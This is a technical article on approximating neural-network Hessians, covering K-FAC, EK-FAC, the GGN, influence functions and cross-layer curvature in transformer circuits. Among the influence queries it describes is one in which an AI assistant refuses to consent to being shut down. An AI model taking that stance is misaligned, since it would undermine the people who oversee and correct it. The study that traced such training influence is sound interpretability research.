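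Measuring each direction separately still discards the correlations between directions. Suppose W is a 2 × 2 matrix and the data are one text with two tokens, with a = g = 2e₁ at the first token and a = g = e₂ at the second. The first token contributes 4 to the gradient of the weight from input 1 to output 1, and the second contributes 1 to the gradient of the weight from input 2 to output 2, so the stacked gradient is (4, 0, 0, 1). The exact block is the outer product of this gradient with itself, which has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 17, along (4, 0, 0, 1).

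The eigenvectors of both factors are again e₁ and e₂, so EK-FAC returns eigenvalues of 16 and 1 along two separate directions. Their sum is correct, but the two off-diagonal entries of 4 are gone. The loss becomes wrong for any change that involves both weights:

| Change to the first and last weights | Exact δᵀHδ | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 64 | 32 |
| 1 and −4 | 0 | 32 |

The two weights interact like the layers of the two-weight network, but they belong to the same matrix, so EK-FAC can lose interactions within a weight matrix as well as between matrices. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that EK-FAC could miss significant off-diagonal terms if the correlations between tokens don't line up with K-FAC's basis.

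If the signs of the two components varied independently from text to text, the off-diagonal entries would average to zero and EK-FAC would be accurate. EK-FAC discards the most information about weights that consistently work together. It also keeps K-FAC's rank-one eigenvectors, so a mechanism that uses many pairs of input and output directions at once, such as copying a token's identity, would appear as many separate directions.

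### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

An influence function estimates how a model's weights and outputs would change if its training data contained one more copy of a given example. It multiplies the gradient of the loss on that example by the inverse Hessian to get the change in the weights, then takes the dot product with the gradient of an output f to get the change in that output:

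influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute these scores for four language models ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The output f was the log-probability of a chosen completion, such as an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences for this completion shared short runs of tokens with it but were mostly unrelated to its meaning. For the largest model, the top sequences included a science-fiction passage about a lonely computer and a story about a person struggling to survive in the desert.

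Large models stop training before they reach a minimum, so their Hessians can have negative eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues therefore used the GGN and added a damping term of one tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue. As a result, the scores approximate a slightly different quantity, the effect of fitting the example a little more while a penalty keeps the weights and outputs close to their current values. Damping also hides some of EK-FAC's errors, because all directions with curvature far below the damping term have nearly the same damped inverse.

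Grosse and colleagues included blocks in their Hessian approximation only for the feed-forward weights. They treated the attention weights, embeddings and normalization parameters as fixed because feed-forward layers contain most of a transformer's parameters and earlier work had located factual knowledge there. The influence scores therefore leave out the weights of attention heads, including those that form the induction circuit.

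Memory was still a constraint. For a matrix with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores two matrices of eigenvectors and one eigenvalue per weight, for a total of M/P + P/M + 1 numbers per weight. If P is four times M, the ratio is 5.25. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues split each factor into two diagonal blocks, lowering the ratio to 3.125. The split also removes every interaction between weights whose inputs or outputs fall in different halves, so three quarters of the entries in each weight matrix's block become zero. The halves follow the order in which the software stores the neurons, which is arbitrary. When they tried the split on the 810-million-parameter model, the scores correlated only slightly less well with those from the full factors.

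Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of compute but happens once per model, and each query then needs only a few matrix multiplications. LiSSA, the traditional solver, approximates the inverse through repeated matrix-vector products and often needs thousands of them per query. With EK-FAC, computing the gradients of the training examples takes the most compute. Searching the whole pre-training corpus would cost as much as pre-training itself, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars, and a separate search for each query would repeat that cost. They instead compressed the query gradients so that many fitted in memory together, computed each training gradient once for all the queries, and searched at least 10 million sequences.

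### How accurate the scores are

LiSSA works with products of the whole GGN, so it keeps the cross-layer blocks that EK-FAC drops. Grosse and colleagues compared both methods with a reference computed by optimizing the weights on the penalized objective. Averaged over five queries on the 810-million-parameter model, the correlation with the reference was about the same for EK-FAC and LiSSA, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients.

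This is limited evidence that influence scores lose little when the cross-layer blocks are set to zero. LiSSA uses noisy estimates from small batches and may stop before it converges, so its own errors could hide the benefit of including those blocks. The reference was also approximate, since it came from many steps of the Adam optimizer. The comparison left out the three larger models, including the one with split factors.

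Agreement with this reference also does not show what would happen if someone retrained the model on different data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three attribution methods, including K-FAC but not EK-FAC, by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the linguistic feature or fact in question.

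Because the approximation is block-diagonal, each score splits into a sum with one term per layer. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread roughly evenly over the layers on average, and that the middle layers accounted for the most abstract connections between texts. With cross-layer blocks, the inverse would also pair the query's gradient in one layer with the training example's gradient in another, and those terms would belong to no single layer.

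Grosse and colleagues describe another limitation that better blocks would not remove. The GGN treats the outputs as linear in the weights, so it cannot model learning in which several weight matrices have to change together nonlinearly, such as the formation of induction heads.

### Uses since 2023

The 2023 study still appears to be the largest documented use of EK-FAC on uncompressed activations and gradients. A case study in *Usable XAI* (2024) applied the method to open models of up to 13 billion parameters. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four GPUs. Its speed tests include K-FAC and EK-FAC, but they use activation and gradient vectors projected onto 64 random dimensions wherever the software allows. The gradient of a weight matrix then has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries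 instead of tens of millions. This may preserve enough information to compare training examples, but the eigenvectors describe a small random slice of the matrix.

Most recent studies use much smaller models. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) reports that scoring 100,000 short documents for a single query took 16 hours on one older GPU, using a model with about a billion parameters. At that rate, 10 million documents would take 1,600 hours per query.

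Papers also differ in which weights they include. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) fits separate blocks for feed-forward layers only, and *Concept Influence* (2026) saves computation by including only some of the layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tests the effect of leaving out attention in a model with 1.6 million feed-forward and attention weights. The accuracy score was 0.612 with both kinds of weights and 0.523 with feed-forward weights alone. The paper describes this loss as not substantial, but it is 15% of the score. The tested model also has only two attention heads, so it may depend on attention less than a large model does.

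These studies keep the block-diagonal approximation. For example, *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) examines interactions between training examples but still sets all curvature between layers to zero.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads and previous-token heads back to the training data, uses larger blocks within attention heads. It stacks the query and key matrices into one matrix before fitting EK-FAC. Both matrices take the same residual stream as input, so a single A serves for both, and G gains entries that pair query gradients with key gradients. These entries preserve some of the interactions that separate blocks would discard.

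The stacked block is still approximate. In the induction example, the query acts at the second "Alice" and the key at the first "Moreau". If G is averaged over single tokens, it pairs only query and key gradients from the same token, so the interaction between the two positions can change the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. Stacking also cannot join the induction head to the previous-token head that supplies its input, because no single A describes both heads, which are in different layers and read different activations.

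## What the cross-layer blocks of the Hessian contain

K-FAC and EK-FAC set to zero every Hessian block that pairs the previous-token head's weights with the induction head's. By the chain rule, each cross-layer block is the sum of a GGN part and a residual part. The GGN part measures how much the two layers' effects on the output overlap, and the residual part is zero unless one layer's effect on the output depends on the other layer's weights.

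### Shared effects and mixed derivatives

Let θᵢ and θⱼ be the parameters of two layers, uₖ the network's k-th output and rₖ the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. For one example, the gradient for layer i is the sum of rₖ ∂uₖ/∂θᵢ over all outputs. A change in layer j alters this gradient in two ways. It moves the outputs, which changes each rₖ at a rate given by C, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. It may also change ∂uₖ/∂θᵢ, the effect of layer i on the outputs. With Jᵢ and Jⱼ for the two layers' first derivatives and E for the average over the data, the cross-layer block is

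Hᵢⱼ = E[JᵢᵀCJⱼ] + E[Σₖ rₖ ∂²uₖ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ]

The block's GGN part is the average of JᵢᵀCJⱼ, which Hong and colleagues interpret as a measure of how similarly two layers move the model's outputs. An entry is positive if raising either of its two weights pushes the outputs the same way, negative if the weights push them in opposite ways, and zero if they affect unrelated outputs. Averaging can also make an entry zero. For example, if two weights reinforce each other on French text and oppose each other equally on English text, their GGN entry is zero on an even mixture of the two.

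The rest of the block is its residual part, which contains the mixed derivatives ∂²uₖ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. Each is the rate at which the effect of weight θᵢ on output uₖ changes as weight θⱼ changes. It is zero if the effects of the two weights add.

Mixed derivatives between layers arise even in networks whose layers are all linear. A layer that multiplies its input a by a matrix W is linear in W and linear in a, so it adds no curvature of its own to either in the rule that Dangel and colleagues use to pass Hessians backward through a network. But a depends on the earlier layers' weights, so changing an earlier weight changes the effect of W on the layer's output. Dangel and colleagues' method gives the exact diagonal blocks of the Hessian but skips these mixed derivatives.

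### A flat direction that needs both layers

The two-layer linear network f = w₁w₂x outputs 2 when w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and x = 1. If the target is also 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the residual term of the Hessian is zero. The Hessian is then the outer product of the output's gradient with itself. The gradient with respect to (w₁, w₂) is (1, 2), so the Hessian has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), with eigenvalues 0 and 5.

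The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 is (2, −1), and it comes from a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying w₁ by any nonzero number c and dividing w₂ by c leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the weights (2, 1), (4, 0.5) and (1, 2) all define the same function. The vector (2, −1) is the direction in which the weights start to move from (2, 1) as c rises from 1.

Without the off-diagonal entries, the eigenvalues are 1 and 4, and no direction is flat.

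| Change to w₁ and w₂ | True loss | Predicted by the Hessian | Predicted by the diagonal blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, −0.1 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.085 |

The diagonal blocks alone make the flat direction look steep and the steep direction look flatter. Each block measures the effect of changing one weight while the other stays fixed, and either change alone alters the output.

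Attention heads have many such symmetries, because the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K act only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the inverse transpose of M leaves this product unchanged. If queries and keys have 64 dimensions, M has 4,096 entries, which gives each head 4,096 flat directions. Models that encode position by rotating the queries and keys have fewer, because M must be compatible with the rotations. When its blocks are positive definite, K-FAC with a separate block for each matrix gives these flat directions positive curvature, so a search for unused directions would miss all of them.

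The GGN has zero curvature along these directions even when the model fits badly, because moving along them doesn't change the outputs to first order, but the full Hessian may have nonzero curvature there. In the earlier example with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and a target of 1, the symmetry direction is δ = (1, −2). Along it, the GGN gives δᵀGδ = 0, while the full Hessian gives −4. A straight step along δ leaves the curve of equal outputs and lowers the output slightly, which here brings it closer to the target. The GGN is therefore better for finding redundant parameters, provided it includes its cross-layer blocks.

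### Serial and parallel networks

A large entry in a cross-layer GGN block does not necessarily mean that one layer uses the other's output. The following comparison is calculated from the chain rule and is not a published finding. Suppose w₁ = w₂ = x = 1 in both a serial network, f = w₁w₂x, and a parallel network, f = (w₁ + w₂)x. Suppose also that each network fits its target perfectly, so the targets are 1 and 2 respectively.

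| | Serial | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each weight on the output | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Rows of the GGN | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 1) |
| Mixed derivative of the output | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in output if w₁ alone becomes 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in output if w₂ alone becomes 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in output if both become 0 | 1 | 2 |

The serial network is the simplest case of composition, and the parallel network is a simple case of redundancy, in which two components make the same contribution and neither depends on the other. Their GGNs are identical, and so are their Hessians, because the fit is perfect. Both Hessians predict a loss of 2 if both weights become zero, which is correct for the parallel network, but the serial network's true loss is 0.5. The GGN's cross-layer blocks therefore cannot by themselves distinguish composition from redundancy.

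The GGN can also miss composition entirely. At w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, a small change in w₂ doesn't affect the serial network's output, because w₂ multiplies zero. The off-diagonal GGN entry is therefore zero, while the mixed derivative is still 1. A pair of heads could be in this position early in training, when the later head can already read a signal that the earlier head doesn't yet write. This is a small example of the limitation Grosse and colleagues describe, that the GGN cannot model the formation of induction heads.

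Transformers combine the serial and parallel arrangements, since each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. A two-layer network of this kind computes (1 + w₁)(1 + w₂)x, which expands to x + w₁x + w₂x + w₁w₂x. At w₁ = w₂ = 0.1 and x = 1, the output is 1.21, of which only the w₁w₂x term, 0.01, passes through both layers.

With squared error, the off-diagonal GGN entry is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Removing the path through both layers lowers it only to 1, so most of the coupling comes from the two layers writing to the same residual stream. A strong measured coupling between two transformer layers is therefore weak evidence that they form a circuit.

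The mixed derivative is 1 if the path exists and 0 if it doesn't. It would still be 1 if both weights were zero, so it doesn't measure how much the path currently contributes. Multiplying it by the two weights gives that contribution, 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01. This works exactly when the output is linear in each layer's weights separately.

### How prediction errors weight the mixed derivatives

Replacing the Hessian with the GGN or the Fisher matrix removes the mixed derivatives. K-FAC makes this replacement first and drops the cross-layer blocks afterwards, so restoring those blocks of the GGN would not recover the mixed derivatives.

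Keeping the full Hessian has limited benefit because it multiplies each mixed derivative by the prediction error rₖ. When the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, these errors average to zero, so the mixed derivatives disappear from the Hessian and only the GGN part remains, however strongly the two layers compose.

The errors don't cancel on memorized text. Suppose there are only two tokens, u is the difference between their logits, and the first token is always correct. If the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the weights are −0.1 for the mixed derivative and 0.09 for the GGN part. At 0.99, they are −0.01 and 0.0099. Both parts shrink at nearly the same rate, and their relative size depends on the network's derivatives. With squared error, C is constant, so a better fit shrinks only the mixed derivatives' contribution.

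For a well-calibrated language model on text like its training data, the loss Hessian should therefore contain little information about composition that the GGN lacks, even if every matrix-vector product is exact. Meterez and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices match, which is consistent with this. The behavioral loss of Bushnaq and colleagues has no residual term at the original weights, so its Hessian contains no mixed derivatives of the model's outputs.

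Differentiating a logit instead of the loss avoids this. The Hessian of a logit consists only of the network's second derivatives, which are not weighted by the error. If f is the logit, the Hessian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) for the serial network and is all zeros for the parallel network. The three-step Hessian-vector product also works for a logit and takes about as much computation as it does for the loss. A researcher has to choose the logit and the positions in the text, for example the logit of "Moreau" after the second "Alice".

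The logit's Hessian cannot replace the GGN, however. In the serial network at (2, 1), the rescaling symmetry runs along (2, −1). The GGN correctly gives zero along this direction, but the logit's Hessian gives −4 because a straight step that way eventually lowers the output.

### The induction circuit in two weights

A reduced version of the induction circuit shows how these quantities behave with real attention. Let w₁ be how strongly the previous-token head writes the trace of "Alice" at the position of "Moreau", and w₂ how strongly the induction head's key matrix reads that trace. The attention score at that position is s = w₁w₂. If 99 other positions have a score of zero, softmax gives "Moreau" a share of the attention equal to eˢ/(eˢ + 99). Let the logit of "Moreau" be ten times this share.

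The mixed derivative has two parts. For a later matrix W with input a, the gradient of the logit with respect to W is gaᵀ, where g is the derivative of the logit with respect to W's output. Differentiating with respect to an earlier weight θ gives

g(∂a/∂θ)ᵀ + (∂g/∂θ)aᵀ

The term g(∂a/∂θ)ᵀ is the reading part, the effect of the earlier weight θ on W's input. The term (∂g/∂θ)aᵀ is a downstream part, the effect of θ on how much the logit responds to W's output. Treating g as a constant during the second differentiation gives the reading part alone.

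| w₁, w₂ | Attention to "Moreau" | Product of first derivatives | Reading | Downstream | Mixed derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2.144, 2.144 | 0.50 | 28.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| 3, 3 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −1.05 | −0.93 |

The cross-layer GGN entry is the product of the first derivatives, multiplied by C. It is zero before the previous-token head writes anything and largest when the circuit partly works. Once attention has settled on "Moreau", the entry is about 220 times smaller than at its peak. A small change to either weight then has little effect, although setting w₁ to zero would lower the logit from 9.9 to 0.1. A reliable circuit can therefore have low curvature, and a ranking by curvature may place it below a circuit whose attention is less settled.

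The mixed derivative in the last row is negative because the circuit is saturated, so strengthening the trace reduces how much a stronger key matrix can add. The reading part is still positive.

Saturation also produces mixed derivatives between components that do not compose. Suppose two previous-token heads each write the trace with strength 1.5, and the key matrix reads the sum with strength 3, so the score is again 9. Neither head reads from the other, but the mixed derivative between their write strengths is −1.05, all of it from the downstream part. This is because the heads can partly replace each other, so the effect of each depends on the other. A logit's mixed derivatives reflect this kind of dependence whether or not the components compose, and only the reading part is specific to composition.

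### Arguments for a block-diagonal Hessian

The theoretical case for dropping off-diagonal blocks goes back to Collobert, who in 2004 studied networks with one hidden layer and two classes. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Collobert found a nearly block-diagonal Hessian with cross-entropy but not with squared error. With cross-entropy, the blocks that pair two different hidden neurons contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. Collobert argued that training pushes p towards 1 and these blocks towards zero.

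Dong and colleagues object that the same factor multiplies the diagonal blocks, so it cannot make the off-diagonal blocks small by comparison. They also observed the structure at random initialization, before training had raised p, in a network with 8 hidden neurons on a 100-class image dataset.

"Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks" proposes that the number of classes, C, is a primary cause of the Hessian's near-block-diagonal structure. In a linear classifier with cross-entropy, the diagonal block for class i has weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the block that pairs classes i and j has weight −pᵢpⱼ. At initialization every probability is about 1/C, so the off-diagonal weight is about 1/(C − 1) times the size of the diagonal weight. This ratio is 1 for two classes and about 0.00003 for the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary.

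For a network with one hidden layer, Dong and colleagues prove that the ratio falls as 1/C_n between output neurons and as 1/√C_n between hidden neurons. Two hidden neurons interact through the products of their output weights, summed over all classes. With independent random weights, the positive and negative products largely cancel. In experiments on synthetic data, they likewise saw no block structure with 2 classes but saw it with 500, regardless of how many clusters the data formed. They do not claim that many classes are the only cause, and they leave Collobert's two-class result unexplained.

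Off-diagonal blocks that are individually small can still have a large combined effect. In the linear classifier there are C_n − 1 off-diagonal blocks for every diagonal one, and their weights add up to exactly the diagonal weight with the opposite sign. They cancel because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the true curvature in that direction is zero. The block-diagonal version gives that direction about as much curvature as any other. The approximation is therefore good in most directions but completely wrong in one out of every C_n for each input feature.

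A more serious limitation for circuits is that these blocks pair neurons within one layer. K-FAC puts all the neurons of a weight matrix in the same block, so the theorems cover interactions that K-FAC keeps and not the cross-layer blocks it drops. Hong and colleagues cite the result as support for the block-diagonal approximation, but caution that it comes from networks with one hidden layer and may not extend to deeper ones.

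Dong and colleagues examined the cross-layer block in experiments, training a network with 8 hidden neurons and 500 classes on random vectors. With cross-entropy loss, the block between the hidden and output layers started with regular stripes, which disappeared during training. The stripes were in the entries that pair a hidden neuron's input weights with the same neuron's output weights. Dong and colleagues attribute their disappearance to the prediction errors shrinking towards zero.

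This is the fading of mixed derivatives described above. But their formula for the block omits its GGN part, which is not zero in general. For input weights wᵢ and the output weights of class j, that part is the average of pⱼ(vⱼᵢ − Σ_c p_c v_cᵢ) xhᵀ over the examples on which neuron i is active, where h holds the hidden activations and vⱼᵢ is the output weight from neuron i to class j. The vanishing stripes therefore show that errors got smaller, not that the two layers stopped affecting the same outputs. The data also had no pattern linking inputs to labels, so the network could only memorize the labels, not learn a general mechanism.

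*Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks* (2018) extends the theoretical case to many layers. It proves that the Fisher matrix of a deep network with random weights is block-diagonal, with one block per neuron, apart from terms of order 1/√n, where n is the scale of the layers' widths. At a width of 4,096, 1/√n is about 0.016. But there are again many such terms, and if each neuron's own block has a size of order 1, the squares of n off-diagonal blocks of order 1/√n also add up to order 1.

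All these proofs assume random weights, but circuits depend on weights that training has aligned. For example, an induction head's key matrix has to read the directions in which the previous-token head writes, and two independent random matrices would align this way only by chance. The proofs therefore describe networks before any circuit has formed. Granziol and Juarev measured large errors from dropping the cross-layer blocks in two trained language models.

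### Exact Hessians of transformer layers

*What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2024) derives some of the blocks exactly for transformers. It works out the full Hessian of a single self-attention layer with squared error and splits it into the GGN and the residual term, then into blocks for the query, key and value matrices.

Without the attention softmax, the residual term is zero in every diagonal block and nonzero only in blocks that pair different matrices. A block-diagonal approximation with one block per matrix would then discard the whole residual term, even if every entry it kept came from the exact Hessian. With softmax, the query and key matrices also have residual terms in their diagonal blocks, but the value matrix still has none because the output is linear in it.

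Part of the residual block between queries and keys exists only because the model stores W_Q and W_K as separate matrices. Ormaniec and colleagues show that this part has no counterpart when a single matrix replaces the product W_QW_Kᵀ, even though the network computes the same function. An interaction in the Hessian can therefore reflect the choice of parameterization. Merging matrices that act only through their product removes some of these interactions, along with the rescaling symmetry.

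In their formulas, curvature also depends on the pattern of attention, because the GGN blocks for queries and keys depend on how much the attended token vectors vary around their weighted average. If every token attends to only one other token, this variation is zero and the blocks vanish. The saturated induction head in the two-weight model is close to this limit.

Hessian entries differ greatly in size between blocks. In a one-block GPT-2 model at initialization, entries in the query block were about a hundred times smaller than those in the value block. This can make plots of the Hessian misleading, because an off-diagonal entry in the GGN can be no larger than the square root of the product of the two corresponding diagonal entries. If a value weight has a curvature of 1 and a query weight has a curvature of 0.01, their off-diagonal entry is at most 0.1, which would look faint next to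 the 1 even if the two weights always moved the outputs in exact proportion. Dong and colleagues plot absolute values, but dividing each off-diagonal entry by its maximum gives a fairer picture of coupling.

*Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev et al., 2025) extends the derivation to a whole transformer block with one attention head, a feed-forward network, residual connections and layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. The paper splits the block's second derivatives into terms from interactions between the block's parts and terms from the curvature of the normalization.

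With ReLU, only the mixed derivative between the two feed-forward matrices is nonzero, as in the serial network. The attention weights and the feed-forward weights also have mixed derivatives, which are zero for neurons that ReLU has switched off.

Normalization, like saturation, produces mixed derivatives without composition. If two components write to the same vector and a normalization step then rescales it, a larger contribution from one changes the effect of the other, even though neither reads the other's output. Because language models normalize the residual stream before computing the logits, a logit's Hessian will usually have nonzero entries even between components that work in parallel.

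Petrov and colleagues checked their formulas against automatic differentiation in a very small configuration, and the results for the full block agreed to about two parts in ten million. The softmax part of their calculation also came from automatic differentiation, so the test independently confirms only the normalization and feed-forward parts. Their block also normalizes after each sublayer, whereas most current language models normalize before it.

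Neither derivation covers two attention layers in sequence, which the induction circuit needs. Ormaniec and colleagues point out that an attention layer uses the previous layer's output three times, to form queries, keys and values. A cross-layer block between two attention layers therefore combines effects through all three. In the induction circuit, the trace of "Alice" affects the second layer through the keys, so even an exact cross-layer block would mix this interaction with those through the queries and values.

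## How large the discarded cross-layer terms are

The chain rule gives the contents of a cross-layer block but not its size in a trained network. Granziol and Juarev found that dropping all of these blocks in two language models caused errors about as large as the Hessian-vector products themselves. Hong and colleagues found that the dropped blocks accounted for a modest part of K-FAC's error in small image classifiers. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained language models without cross-layer curvature and lost only part of the speedup from second-order optimization. These results don't necessarily conflict, because each study used a different matrix, kind of vector and measure of error.

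### Masked probes

Granziol and Juarev treat each transformer layer as one block. For each layer b, they compare two products:

1. Draw a probe vector v with random Gaussian entries, scale it to length 1 and compute Hv. Keep only the entries for layer b.
2. Set v to zero outside layer b, multiply this masked probe by H, and again keep only the entries for layer b.

The full product contains the effect of moving every layer, while the masked product contains only the effect of layer b's own diagonal block, so their difference is what a block-diagonal approximation discards. Granziol and Juarev divide the length of this difference by the length of the full product to get a relative error, and also report the cosine similarity between the two products. A block-diagonal Hessian would give an error of 0 and a cosine of 1.

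The Hessian of the two-weight network has rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). For the probe (1, 1), the first layer's entry is 7 in the full product and 4 in the masked one, a relative error of 3/7, or 0.43. For (1, −1), the entries are 1 and 4, a relative error of 3.

The results for the language models are averages over layers, with the standard deviation across layers after the ± sign:

| Model | Data | Layers | Length of the difference | Relative error | Cosine similarity |
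|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6B | WikiText | 28 | 0.082 ± 0.054 | 0.941 ± 0.059 | 0.311 ± 0.120 |
| DeepSeek coder, 1.3B | Coding problems | 24 | 0.0044 ± 0.0044 | 1.214 ± 0.150 | 0.004 ± 0.127 |

Granziol and Juarev conclude that block-diagonal approximations "can fail catastrophically". They also claim that the failure persists or worsens under fine-tuning. They base this on the coder, which they fine-tuned on programming problems before testing. But the two tests use different models, data and losses (the coder's loss counts only the tokens of the solution). To support the claim about fine-tuning, they would need to test the same model before and after it.

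### From relative error to the size of the blocks

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the diagonal blocks matter more than a relative error of 0.94 might imply.

Split layer b's part of Hv into a kept part k, which comes from its diagonal block, and a dropped part d, which comes from all the other layers. For a random probe of length 1 in a model with P parameters, the average squared lengths are

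E‖k‖² = ‖H_bb‖² / P

E‖d‖² = Σ_{c≠b} ‖H_bc‖² / P

where ‖H_bc‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the block that pairs layers b and c. The two parts are perpendicular on average. Reversing the sign of v everywhere outside layer b reverses d and leaves k alone, and the reversed probe is just as likely as the original.

If the curvature is spread over many directions, a single probe comes close to these averages. Then

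(relative error)² ≈ Σ_{c≠b} ‖H_bc‖² / Σ_c ‖H_bc‖²

The right-hand side is the off-diagonal blocks' share of the squared norm of layer b's row of blocks. The squared cosine is approximately the remaining share, so the two should add up to about 1.

In the two-weight network, the first row is (4, 3) and the off-diagonal share is 9/25, or 0.36. Over the two probes, the average squared difference is 9 and the average squared full entry is (49 + 1)/2 = 25, which gives the same ratio. The single-probe errors of 0.43 and 3 scatter widely around the square root of this ratio, 0.6, because each layer has only one weight, rather than the millions in a real layer.

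The Qwen figures pass this check. A quantity's mean square is its squared mean plus its squared standard deviation, which gives 0.889 for the relative error and 0.111 for the cosine, a total of 1.000. Independent numerical errors in the two products would tend to push the total above 1, so there is little sign of them here.

About 89% of the squared norm in an average layer's row therefore lies in cross-layer blocks, but it is spread over 27 of them. If the 28 layers contain all the weights that the probe moved, an average cross-layer block has 0.889/27 = 0.033 of the squared norm and the diagonal block has 0.111, which is 3.4 times as much. The diagonal block's norm is 1.8 times as large.

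The number of layers has a strong effect on the relative error. For a model with 28 layers, the formula gives:

| Norm of an average cross-layer block, relative to the diagonal block | Off-diagonal share | Relative error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 0.54 (Qwen) | 89% | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.19 |

If each cross-layer block were only a fifth as large as a diagonal block, the cross-layer blocks together would already hold more than half of the squared norm. The coupling in Qwen is well above that, so the measurement is good evidence that cross-layer curvature is not negligible. It doesn't show that two layers interact more strongly with each other than each does with itself.

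Large numbers of small entries also explain how Ilin could find the Hessian of OPT-125M approximately diagonal. In a plot of 25 weights from each of the model's 72 weight matrices, entries 1% as large as the diagonal ones would be hard to see. But across a full row of the Hessian, with one entry for each of the 85 million weights in those matrices, the squares of such entries would add up to about 8,500 times the square of the diagonal entry.

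### Embeddings and the residual term

The 28 blocks are transformer layers, and Granziol and Juarev do not state whether the probe also moved the token embeddings, which hold about a quarter of the weights in Qwen3-0.6B, the model of this size with 28 layers. If it did, the dropped 89% includes each layer's interaction with the embeddings as well as with the other layers. The average block between two layers would then be smaller than calculated above, and the factor of 3.4 would be a lower bound. The embeddings' contribution could be large, because the model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce the logits, and Meterez and colleagues found that the sharpest directions of their small model lay mostly in the matrix that produces the logits.

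The test also concerns the full Hessian, whereas K-FAC approximates the GGN. Some of the 89% may therefore be residual curvature that K-FAC would miss even if it included every cross-layer block.

The GGN has no negative eigenvalues, so the squared norm of a block that pairs two layers cannot exceed the product of the norms of their diagonal blocks. The diagonal blocks of n layers therefore hold at least 1/n of the GGN's total squared norm. For 28 layers this minimum is 3.6%, which the GGN reaches only if all the layers affect the outputs in the same way and equally strongly. The Hessian has no such minimum, and its residual term can be zero everywhere on the diagonal, as in the two-weight network.

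Masked probes would work just as well with GGN-vector products. In *Block-Diagonal Hessian-Free Optimization for Training Neural Networks*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2017) compute such a product as Jᵀ(C(Jv)), with one forward and one backward pass. Running the same probe with both Hessian-vector and GGN-vector products would separate the curvature that K-FAC loses by dropping cross-layer blocks from the curvature it loses by replacing the Hessian with the GGN.

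### A relative error above 1

The average squared error and average squared cosine should sum to 1. Qwen's results pass this check, but the coder's fail it, with averages of 1.50 and 0.02 and a sum of 1.51.

Large cross-layer blocks cannot explain an average relative error of 1.21 together with a cosine near 0. If every diagonal block were zero, the masked product would be zero and the relative error exactly 1. The observed values require a masked product about 70% as long as the full product and nearly perpendicular to it, so the dropped part would have to point largely against the kept part in layer after layer. With exact products and a random probe, the dropped part should point against the kept part no more often than along it.

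A few very large eigenvalues could produce chance alignments between the two parts. The errors would then fall on both sides of 1, and the cosines would be far from zero, some positive and some negative. The coder's cosines have a standard deviation of only 0.127, and part of that comes from the last layer, where Granziol and Juarev report a substantially higher cosine than elsewhere.

Numerical noise is a better explanation. If each product contains an independent error, the error in the masked product is perpendicular to the full product and adds to the difference between them. If both products were pure noise of equal size, the relative error would be √2, or 1.41, and the cosine would be 0. The coder's relative error of 1.21 is what we would expect if noise made up about half of the squared length of the full product.

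The absolute sizes support the same conclusion. The typical finite-difference error in bfloat16 is about 0.01, which comes to 0.002 per layer if it is spread evenly over 24 layers. This is close to the noise needed to explain the coder's results, about 0.0025 per layer. In float32 the typical error is a thousand times smaller and would not matter.

The fine-tuning setup allowed mixed-precision arithmetic, but Granziol and Juarev give neither the precision nor the step size for the test itself, so noise is only a conjecture. Repeating one product with a different step size would show whether noise is the cause. Until then, the Qwen figures are the better evidence, and the coder's figures should not count as evidence that cross-layer coupling is stronger in fine-tuned models. Granziol and Juarev say the last layer's cosine is higher because it has no later layers to mix with. A larger signal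 in that layer, less affected by noise, would also raise the cosine.

### Shares of the error in small networks

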